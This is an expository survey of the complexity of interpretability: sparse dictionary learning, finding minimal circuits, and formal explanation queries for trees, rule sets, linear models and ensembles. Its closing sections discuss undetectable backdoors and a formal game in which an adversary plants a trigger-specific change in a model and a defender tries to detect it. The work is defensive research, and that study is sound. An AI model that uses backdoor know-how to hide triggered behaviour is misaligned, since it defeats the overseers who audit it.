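*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares circuits in dense and sparse models trained on simple logical proofs. When circuits were compared as groups of connections, those from a dense model and a model with 75 percent of its weights set to zero overlapped little, sometimes hardly more than expected by chance. Lists of the ten most important attention heads overlapped much more, but most of this apparent agreement disappeared when ties between equally important heads were broken at random instead of by a fixed rule.

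### Dictionaries of features

Retraining a large model with sparse weights usually takes too much compute, so many researchers leave the weights unchanged and look for sparsity in the activations. A single neuron in a dense model often responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in activation space and using only a few features at once.

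Dictionary learning tries to recover those directions. Given many activation vectors x with d coordinates, it looks for a dictionary D, whose columns are the feature directions, and a sparse code z for each x, with only k non-zero entries, such that x ≈ Dz. Even when D is known, finding the best code is sparse regression with the columns of D as features, which is NP-hard in general.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that attempts both tasks at once. In a common version it computes

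z = TopK(Wx + b), then x̂ = Dz + c

where TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. Gradient training adjusts W, D, b and c to bring x̂ close to x. Since W and b produce the code in a single step, the network never searches over combinations of features, and nothing guarantees that it finds the best code or the right dictionary.

Other algorithms do have guarantees, if the data meet certain conditions. Suppose two features a and b are each active on 10 percent of inputs, independently, and two neurons record a + b and a − b. Each neuron is active on about 19 percent of inputs, but their sum, 2a, is active on only 10 percent. We can therefore find a feature by looking for the weighted sum of neurons that is most often zero. Spielman, Wang and Wright turned this idea into a polynomial-time algorithm in 2012. It recovers the dictionary exactly if the codes are random and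 sparse enough and the feature directions are linearly independent, so there can be no more features than neurons.

Superposition violates that last condition. Arora, Ge and Moitra later gave an algorithm for dictionaries with more elements than coordinates, provided the elements are nearly orthogonal. Two activations that share a feature then have a noticeably larger inner product than two that don't, and the algorithm uses this to group inputs by shared features. The number of active features must stay well below 1/c, where c is the largest absolute cosine between two dictionary elements, and the active features must be close to a random selection.

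### Testing recovery against known features

The true features of an ordinary language model are unknown, so nobody can check these conditions directly. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) therefore trained a small model on children's stories, designing the model so that its features are known by construction. Each layer has 8,192 neurons that add to a vector with 256 coordinates, but only the eight most active neurons can contribute at any moment. Their combined output is always a sum of eight known directions, weighted by the neurons' activations.

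The neurons were also fairly easy to interpret. A language model described each sampled neuron from the texts that activated it most, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would activate on other texts. The predictions were right 87 percent of the time for the sparse model's neurons and 61 percent of the time for those of a dense model with the same prediction loss. The sparse model needed eight times as many neurons to reach that loss.

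Korznikov and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of one layer, using the correct number of features and k. The average cosine between a true direction and the nearest learned one was 0.465, while a dictionary of random directions would score about 0.24. The autoencoder therefore did better than chance but was far from recovering the true dictionary, even though an exact sparse description existed.

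This model may well not meet the conditions for guaranteed recovery. Among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions, the largest cosine, c, is about one third, so 1/c is about 3, and the model uses eight directions at a time. Trained directions aren't random, so the calculation is only a rough guide. But it shows that high-dimensional vectors can be nearly orthogonal on average and still not be orthogonal enough for the theorem to apply.

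Poor optimization probably explains part of the gap. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input. The transcoder has nearly the same form as the layer, so it could in principle copy the layer almost exactly. Its average cosine was higher, at 0.709, but training still missed many of the true directions.

The requirement that features appear at random is also doubtful. Suppose every input about a dog activates an "animal" direction a and a "dog" direction g, while inputs about other animals activate only a. Representing a dog takes two active elements with the dictionary {a, g} but only one with {a, a + g}, so a method that rewards sparsity favors the second dictionary, in which the "animal" element is inactive for dogs. AISI's *Interpretability*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists such "holes" among the known problems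 of sparse decomposition.

Sparse dictionaries can also distort the steps of a computation. Cross-layer transcoders are transcoders whose features can write to several later layers. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with known Boolean circuits, that they can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations, losing the intermediate steps while matching the model's behaviour. A learned dictionary may not be necessary for tracing circuits. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons form as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

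### The smallest circuit in a trained network

Finding the smallest circuit is hard even when the network is fixed and its neurons are the right units. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this problem for multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks of neurons arranged in layers. A circuit is sufficient for an input if removing all other neurons doesn't change the network's output for that input.

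In the alarm example used for short rule lists, alarms 1 to 4 each rang for one of four failed pumps, alarm 5 for the first two and alarm 6 for the last two. The same example becomes a circuit problem in a network with one neuron per alarm, all active on the given input. The network also has one neuron per pump, which is active if any of that pump's alarm neurons is, and an output neuron that requires all four pump neurons to be active. A sufficient circuit must keep the output neuron, every pump neuron and enough alarm neurons to cover all the pumps. The smallest has 1 + 4 + 2 = 7 neurons, and finding it means solving set cover.

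Sparse weights don't remove this difficulty. If every pump has exactly two alarms and every alarm covers at most three pumps, the task becomes vertex cover on graphs with at most three edges per vertex, which is still NP-hard. A tree of two-input "and" neurons can replace the output neuron, so every neuron takes input from at most two others and sends output to at most three.

Adolfi and colleagues analyse several kinds of query. A local query concerns given inputs, and a global one concerns every possible input:

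| Query | Local | Global |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit: do some k neurons reproduce the output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: does removing some k neurons change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping: does fixing some k neurons at a set value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: does copying k neurons' activations from another input also transfer its output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
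| Necessary circuit: do some k neurons include a member of every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k neurons from a given group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |

In each case, "k neurons" means at most k. A coNP-complete problem is as hard as proving that a formula has no satisfying assignment, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder. For a global sufficient circuit, even after guessing the right neurons, it is hard to check that they work on every input. Local NP-complete queries are easier in one practical respect, because a computer can translate them into satisfiability problems and use existing solvers.

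Keeping the network and the circuit small doesn't necessarily make a sufficient circuit easy to find. The problem remains W[1]-hard when the parameters include the number of layers, the largest weight and the size of the circuit. Under standard assumptions, Adolfi and colleagues also rule out polynomial-time algorithms that come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, or arbitrarily close to it in percentage terms. The alarm network suggests a stronger limit. If each alarm's signal has to pass through a long chain of neurons, the size of the circuit is almost proportional to the number of alarms it keeps, so approximating the smallest circuit within any constant factor is as hard as approximating set cover.

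These are worst cases, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Gao and colleagues used gradient training to choose which nodes to keep. They ran 256 searches for each combination of model and task and still had to remove some unnecessary nodes by hand.

### Queries with fast algorithms

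Some queries become tractable when they don't require the smallest circuit. A quasi-minimal sufficient circuit reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron whose removal would break the circuit. The other neurons may or may not be necessary.

Binary search can find a circuit that gives the correct output for a given input but fails if one particular neuron is removed. List the neurons in any order, and let i be the number removed from the front of the list. The output is correct when i = 0, and we assume it is wrong when all the neurons are removed. Each step tests the midpoint of the range and keeps the half that starts with a correct output and ends with a wrong one. The search stops when the circuits at the two ends differ by one neuron, and the larger circuit is the result. For 10,000 neurons, this takes about 14 runs of the network.

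In the alarm network, a removal order that begins with alarms 5 and 1 gives a circuit of ten neurons. Removing alarm 5 is harmless, but removing alarm 1 as well leaves the first pump uncovered, so alarm 1 is a breaking point. Alarms 3 and 4 remain in the circuit even though alarm 6 makes them unnecessary. An engineer can use this circuit to disable the behaviour but can't rely on it to be the shortest explanation.

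Deleting neurons one at a time until any further single deletion would break the behaviour gives more information, but doesn't guarantee that every smaller part fails. For example, deleting either of two neurons alone might break the behaviour, while deleting both restores it. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether a fast algorithm can always find a circuit, of whatever size, that contains no smaller sufficient circuit.

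Patching has a similar quasi-minimal version with a polynomial-time algorithm. It is also easy to find neurons that respond above some level to every input in one set and below it to every input in another, because each neuron can be checked separately. The difficulty of checking robustness depends mainly on the size of the suspected group. With 20 suspected neurons, there are about a million subsets to remove and test, however large the rest of the network is.

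### Proving that one part is unnecessary

Adolfi and colleagues' global queries require finding a whole set of neurons. Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, shows that a much smaller question about the inputs of a fixed system is already hard, namely whether one input can be removed without changing any decision. This question is coNP-complete when the system is a compact program over yes/no inputs, even if there are only two possible decisions.

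Proving that an input is unnecessary can be as hard as proving that a logical formula has no satisfying assignment. For any formula, we can build a system with an extra input y that outputs 1 exactly when the formula is true and y is 1. If no assignment satisfies the formula, the output is always 0 and y is unnecessary. Otherwise, the output depends on y. The same construction works if y is a neuron inside the network instead of an input.

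Simas proves that when all combinations of inputs can occur, there is exactly one smallest sufficient set, made up of the inputs that individually matter. When some combinations can't occur, several sets may work. If two sensors always agree, for instance, a set can leave out either one but not both. Choosing a sufficient set within a size limit then becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for systems given as circuits.

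A readable structure can make the proof easy. Simas examined a decision tree that classifies digits from 16 image blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to reproduce all its predictions on 510 test images, but 15 were necessary on all 4.3 billion possible images. The audit checked whether any two leaves with different predictions were compatible with the same values of the retained blocks, which didn't require testing every image. The retained blocks are sufficient exactly when no such pair exists.

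### Small circuits that call opaque functions

Researchers may be able to understand how the main parts of a model fit together without understanding each part. *Computational Complexity Theory*, another agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, proposes to model this as a small circuit that calls heuristic functions treated as opaque. The rule lists that defer to a black box are a simple example. If a top-level circuit depends only on the yes/no answers of four opaque functions, an engineer can inspect all 16 combinations of answers, however large the functions are. She still doesn't know which combinations occur, or whether an answer means what its name suggests.

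The proposal so far contains open questions and no theorems. One question concerns backdoors, which make a model behave differently on a secret trigger input. Existing proofs that backdoors can be undetectable use cryptography, and AISI notes that most encryption needs large circuits. AISI asks whether those proofs would still hold if the top-level circuit had to be small. Limiting that circuit's size can't be enough if the opaque functions are unrestricted, because one of them could contain the whole backdoor.

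## Explaining and checking a model after it is learned

Inspecting even a small model can take a lot of computation. An engineer may ask why a model flagged a particular pump, what would have changed the prediction, or whether the model behaves strangely on untested inputs. The difficulty of answering these questions can differ greatly from the difficulty of learning the model. For example, small decision trees are hard to find, but most questions about them are easy to answer. Explaining a single prediction from a rule list with three conditions per rule can be intractable, even though such lists are easy to learn.

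### Four queries about one prediction

This tree makes the same predictions as the earlier four-leaf tree for the six pumps, but it starts with a different question and so needs six leaves:

- Serviced?
  - Yes: hot?
    - Yes: no failure
    - No: noisy?
      - Yes: failure
      - No: no failure
  - No: hot?
    - Yes: failure
    - No: noisy?
      - Yes: failure
      - No: no failure

It predicts failure for a pump that is serviced, cold and noisy. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, study four queries about such a prediction:

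| Query | For this pump | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes: how few readings must change to flip the prediction? | Making it quiet is enough, and so is making it hot | 1 |
| Sufficiency check: do certain readings guarantee the prediction, whatever the others are? | "Cold" and "noisy" do | yes |
| Smallest sufficient set: how few readings guarantee it? | No single reading does | 2 |
| Completions: with only some readings fixed, what share of the ways to fill in the rest gives the same prediction? | With only "noisy" fixed | 3/4 |

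The path to this prediction tests three readings, although two are enough. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) cites a proof that paths in decision trees can contain arbitrarily many unnecessary tests, so a path can be a poor explanation of a prediction.

A program can answer three of the queries in one pass over the tree. For the fewest changes, it goes through every leaf with the opposite prediction, counts the answers on the leaf's path that don't match the pump, and takes the lowest count. To test whether some readings are sufficient, it ignores all branches that contradict them and checks whether the remaining leaves all make the same prediction. To count completions, it gives each remaining leaf a share of 1/2^q, where q is the number of unfixed readings on its path. When only "noisy" is fixed, three failure leaves remain, each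 with a share of 1/4.

### Trees, linear models and networks

Barceló and colleagues use these queries to compare types of model. They call one type more interpretable than another for a given query if the query is in a strictly lower complexity class for that type. Their decision diagrams are trees whose branches may merge, and no path tests the same reading twice.

| Query | Decision diagrams | Linear thresholds | Multilayer networks |
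|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Sufficiency check | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Completions | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A #P-complete problem is as hard as counting all the assignments that satisfy a logical formula.

Questions about a linear threshold model are easy to answer because each reading changes the total by a fixed amount. For example, a model might predict failure when 4·leaking − 2·serviced + hot ≥ 1. If a pump is leaking, unserviced and hot, those readings support the prediction with strengths 4, 2 and 1. To find the smallest set of readings that guarantees the prediction, a program fixes the strongest readings first. "Leaking" is enough by itself, since the total can't fall below 2 whatever the other readings are. To find the fewest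 changes that would reverse the prediction, the program reverses the strongest readings first. Stopping the leak leaves a total of 1, which still means failure, but servicing the pump as well lowers the total to −1, so two changes are needed.

Counting completions for a linear threshold model is equivalent to counting the selections of weights whose total stays within a limit. This is hard only when the weights have many digits. For a hospital score with small whole-number weights, dynamic programming over the possible totals counts the completions quickly.

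Networks are harder because they can represent any logical formula. For a given graph, one can build a network that outputs 1 when every edge has at least one end set to "yes". If all readings start at "no", the fewest changes that flip the output form a smallest vertex cover, which is NP-hard to find. Barceló and colleagues prove, under an assumption from parameterized complexity, that the fewest-changes query is strictly easier for networks with 6 layers than with 36 if the weights have few digits.

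### Why the smallest sufficient set is hard to find

The only hard entry for decision diagrams is hard even for a single tree. The proof starts from the dominating set problem on a set of points with arrows between some of them and no cycles. The goal is to choose as few points as possible so that every other point has an arrow from a chosen one.

Suppose there are five points, with arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to each of 3, 4 and 5. The matching tree uses one yes/no reading per point. It checks readings 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order until one is "no", and predicts failure if all five are "yes". At the first "no", it switches to the readings for the points with arrows to that point, and predicts failure if at least one of them is "yes". In the input to explain, every reading is "yes".

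Readings 1 and 2 are sufficient for this prediction. If reading 5, 4 or 3 is the first "no", the tree checks reading 2, which is "yes". Reading 1 alone is not sufficient, because readings 5 and 2 could then both be "no". In general, a set of readings is sufficient exactly when every point outside it has an arrow from some point inside it. Such sets are called dominating sets, and finding the smallest one is NP-hard. The tree itself is small, with at most about n²/2 questions for n points.

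Checking any one set takes a single pass over the tree, but there are 2^n sets to check. It takes less computation to find a subset-minimal set, which stops being sufficient if any reading is removed. A program can start with all the readings and go through them in turn, dropping each one if the rest are still sufficient. In the example, a program that tries reading 2 first can drop it, because point 2 has an arrow from point 1. It must then keep readings 1, 3, 4 and 5, even though a different set of only two readings is sufficient.

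### Rules and monotone models

When a rule set makes a positive prediction, the rule that applied is a sufficient set and so explains the prediction, but it may include unnecessary conditions. For example, if the rules are "hot and noisy" and "hot and quiet", the first rule applies to a hot, noisy pump, but "hot" alone guarantees the prediction. A condition is unnecessary if the rule set covers every case that meets the rule's other conditions, and checking this is coNP-complete in general.

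*On the Tractability of Explaining Decisions of Classifiers* (Cooper and Marques-Silva, 2021) points out that negative predictions of a rule set are easier to explain. A set of readings guarantees a prediction of "no failure" exactly when it violates at least one condition in every rule, and a program can check the rules one by one.

Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, work out which properties of a model make explanations cheap. Their results for a single model include these, where k is the number of readings in the explanation and n the number available:

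| Task | One tree | One rule set or rule list |
|---|---|---|
| Subset-minimal sufficient set | polynomial | coNP-hard, even if all rules are short |
| Smallest sufficient set | NP-hard, but takes about n^k steps | coNP-hard, but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of rules |
| Fewest changes | polynomial | NP-hard, but fixed-parameter tractable in the number of changes and the longest rule together |

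The last entry is simple to explain for rule sets. To turn a predicted failure into "no failure", a program picks a rule that applies and tries violating each of its conditions, then does the same with any rule that still applies. With at most four conditions per rule and three changes, the program tries at most 4³ = 64 combinations. Explaining a short list of rules therefore takes little computation, even though the general problem is hard.

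Siala and colleagues ask when a person can find such an explanation for a rule set's prediction by hand. If no two rules that predict different outcomes can apply to the same input, the conditions of the rule that applied are a sufficient set. For that set to be minimal, the rules must also have no superfluous conditions. They tested widely used rule learners and found that these produce rule sets with conflicts, superfluous conditions or both.

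Monotone models are easy to explain however large they are. To check whether some readings guarantee a predicted failure, a program sets all the others to "no" and runs the model once. The downward walk used to learn monotone rules repeats this check for each reading to find a subset-minimal set, one from which no reading can be removed. Finding the smallest set can still be intractable. The network built from a graph's edges is monotone, and when all its readings are "yes", its sufficient sets are exactly the graph's vertex covers, so finding the smallest set means finding a minimum vertex cover.

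Cooper and Marques-Silva prove a general version of this connection. Suppose that fixing some of the inputs to any model in a family always gives another model in that family. Then one can efficiently compute a subset-minimal explanation of a positive prediction exactly when one can efficiently test whether a model in the family always predicts "yes".

### Models that vote

An ensemble, such as a random forest of many decision trees, combines the predictions of several models by a vote. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir et al., 2025) shows that all four queries are intractable for ensembles of trees even when each tree has constant size, so making the trees smaller doesn't remove the difficulty.

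Using fewer trees does make explanations easier to compute. Every input reaches one leaf in each tree, so a program can go through all combinations of leaves, discard those whose paths contradict each other, and count the votes in the rest. Three trees with 16 leaves each have 4,096 combinations, but a hundred such trees have about 10^120. For any fixed number of trees, this method answers every query in polynomial time except finding the smallest sufficient set, which is already hard for a single tree. Bassan and colleagues conclude that a few deep trees are better than many shallow ones. Their conclusion is about computing explanations, and a person may find a deep tree harder to read.

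For ensembles of linear models, by contrast, checking whether a set is sufficient and finding the fewest changes that alter a prediction are already intractable with two models, and finding the smallest sufficient set is Σ₂ᵖ-complete with five. Suppose one model predicts failure when a weighted total is at least 1,000,000, the other predicts failure when the same total is at most 1,000,000, and the ensemble predicts failure only when both do. The ensemble can then predict failure only if some selection of the weights adds up to exactly 1,000,000. Deciding whether such a selection exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. As with completions for a single linear model, this source of difficulty disappears if the weights are small whole numbers.

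### Models that add

In an additive model, each feature has its own function, and the prediction depends on their weighted sum:

score(x) = β₀ + β₁f₁(x₁) + … + β_k f_k(x_k)

An engineer can plot each function separately, for example one curve for temperature and another for vibration. Linear models are the special case in which every curve is a straight line. The functions can be splines, which are smooth curves pieced together from polynomials, or they can be small neural networks or boosted trees, which are ensembles that add up the outputs of many trees. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, find that the cost of an explanation depends on this choice and on the values the features can take:

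| Feature values | Functions | Sufficiency check, smallest set | Fewest changes | Completions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few possible values | any | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| A large range, or continuous | splines | polynomial | polynomial | #P-complete |
| A large range, or continuous | networks or boosted trees | coNP-hard | NP-complete | #P-complete |

To check whether some feature values guarantee a prediction, a program needs only the lowest and highest values of the functions for the other features. If a feature has five possible values, the program can try all five. A spline's lowest point is easy to find because each piece is a polynomial of low degree. But a network with a single input can have exponentially many bends, and its lowest point may be at any of them.

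The computation needed to explain a model can also depend on whether it outputs a number or a yes/no decision, as it does for Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. A feature's share is the average change in the expected output when its value becomes known, taken over all orders in which the features could become known. If the features are independent and the additive model outputs a number, such as a repair cost, each feature's share is its own term minus that term's average. When the terms are splines, computing the shares takes polynomial time. If a cutoff turns the output into a yes/no decision, the effect of one feature depends on all the others, and the same task becomes #P-complete. Computing Shapley values for a single decision tree still takes polynomial time.

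### Explanations that usually hold

A set of readings that guarantees a prediction whatever the other readings are is often too large to be useful, so researchers also study sets that keep the prediction with probability at least δ. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) treat the different kinds of explanation as one problem, which is to find the smallest set S of readings whose value v(S) is at least δ. For a sufficient set, v(S) is the probability that the prediction stays the same when S is fixed and the other readings vary. For a set of changes, it is the probability that varying S flips the prediction.

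In an explanation of a single input, fixing more readings can lower the fraction of completions that preserve the prediction. For the serviced, cold, noisy pump, fixing "noisy" preserves the predicted failure in 3/4 of completions, but fixing both "noisy" and "serviced" preserves it in only half. So dropping readings one at a time can stop at a set that isn't minimal, as it can with neurons in a circuit. Bassan and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Arenas and others that finding even a subset-minimal set of this kind is NP-hard for a single decision tree.

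When v(S) is averaged over all inputs, it regains the missing property of never falling as S grows. For sufficient sets, v(S) becomes the probability that two random pumps with the same readings in S receive the same prediction. If all combinations of readings are equally likely in the six-leaf tree, this probability is 0.5 with no readings, 0.625 with noise, and 0.75 with noise and servicing. Because v(S) never falls as S grows, dropping readings one at a time always ends with a subset-minimal set. Finding a set this way takes polynomial time for trees with independent features, and for any model that runs in polynomial time if the probabilities come from a fixed dataset.

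The smallest set is also easier to approximate globally than for a single prediction. For independent features and a fixed dataset, Bassan and colleagues find a global set of changes that is larger than the smallest by at most a factor logarithmic in the number of records. For a single prediction, no bounded factor is possible unless P = NP. The global set can help an engineer decide which sensors matter across the plant, but it doesn't explain any single prediction.

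### Does query cost measure understanding?

Most definitions of interpretability concern human understanding, which may have little to do with the worst-case running time of a query. Barceló and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They don't claim to have found the right notion of interpretability, and are only testing whether a formal measure matches common beliefs. By their measure, trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks, as is commonly believed, but the comparison between trees and linear models depends on the query. They also acknowledge that worst-case analysis may be a poor guide to practice.

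Query cost seems more useful for measuring whether a program can audit a large model than whether a person can read a small one. For a linear model with 10,000 weights, a program can quickly find the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine a prediction, but nobody could take in the whole model. Finding that set is NP-hard for decision trees in general, but for a tree with 20 inputs a program can try all 1,048,576 possible sets.

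Another problem is that the queries count inputs that can't occur. Suppose no serviced pump is ever both hot and noisy. Then "noisy" alone guarantees failure in the six-leaf tree, and the explanation doesn't need "cold". *Hard to Explain* (Amir, Bassan and Katz, 2024) pairs the model with a second one that recognises realistic inputs, and proves that the second model can determine how hard the explanation is to compute. If the second model is a neural network, finding a sufficient set for a simple tree can become NP-hard. If it is also a decision tree, a program can combine the two into one tree, and the explanation remains easy to compute. Linear models don't have this advantage, because two of them generally can't be combined into a single linear model.

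### Hidden behaviour on rare inputs

None of these queries is designed to find a backdoor. Random testing almost never finds the trigger input, but a defender may not need to find it in advance if she can recognise it when someone submits it to the model.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) formalise this task as a game in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. An adversary starts with a model from some class and then receives a trigger drawn at random from the input distribution. The adversary produces another model from the class that gives a different output on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a tiny fraction ε of inputs. The defender receives either the original model with an ordinary random input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to tell which. A class is defendable if the defender can succeed with high probability whenever ε is small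 enough, and efficiently defendable if the defender can do so in polynomial time. The trigger must be random because defence may be impossible if the adversary can choose it.

Any efficient PAC learner gives an efficient defence. The defender labels random inputs with the model she received, trains a hypothesis on them, and raises an alarm if the hypothesis and the model disagree on the input in question. Suppose the learner needs 1,000 examples and ε is one in 100,000. The chance that the alteration affects any of the labels is then at most 1 percent. If it affects none, she learns the same hypothesis she would have learned from the original model. If that hypothesis has an error of 5 percent, it agrees with the original model on a random trigger 95 percent of the time, and so disagrees with the altered model. She also raises a false alarm on 5 percent of ordinary inputs.

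If computing time is unlimited, the VC dimension largely determines whether a class is defendable, much as it determines whether a class is learnable. Christiano and colleagues show that the two properties differ when computing time is limited. Under cryptographic assumptions, some efficiently defendable classes are not efficiently learnable, and the class of all polynomial-size circuits is not even efficiently defendable.

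Small decision trees are an example of a class for which defence is easier than learning. When inputs are uniform, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree an input lands. In a tree with 16 leaves, at most 16/512, or about 3 percent, of inputs reach a leaf deeper than eight questions. The trigger is random, so in the original tree it almost certainly reaches a leaf at depth eight or less. If it also reached such a leaf in the altered tree, the two paths together would fix at most 16 readings. The trees would then disagree on every input with those readings, which is at least one input in 65,536. If ε is smaller than that, the altered tree must send the trigger to a deeper leaf. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever an input lands below depth eight, with false alarms on at most about 3 percent of inputs.

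This check takes no longer than making a prediction, whereas no known method learns small trees from uniform random examples in polynomial time. But nobody has proved that small trees are hard to learn from such examples, so the comparison doesn't prove that defence is possible where efficient learning isn't. The argument also depends on uniform inputs. AISI lists it as an open problem whether any natural class of models is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable.
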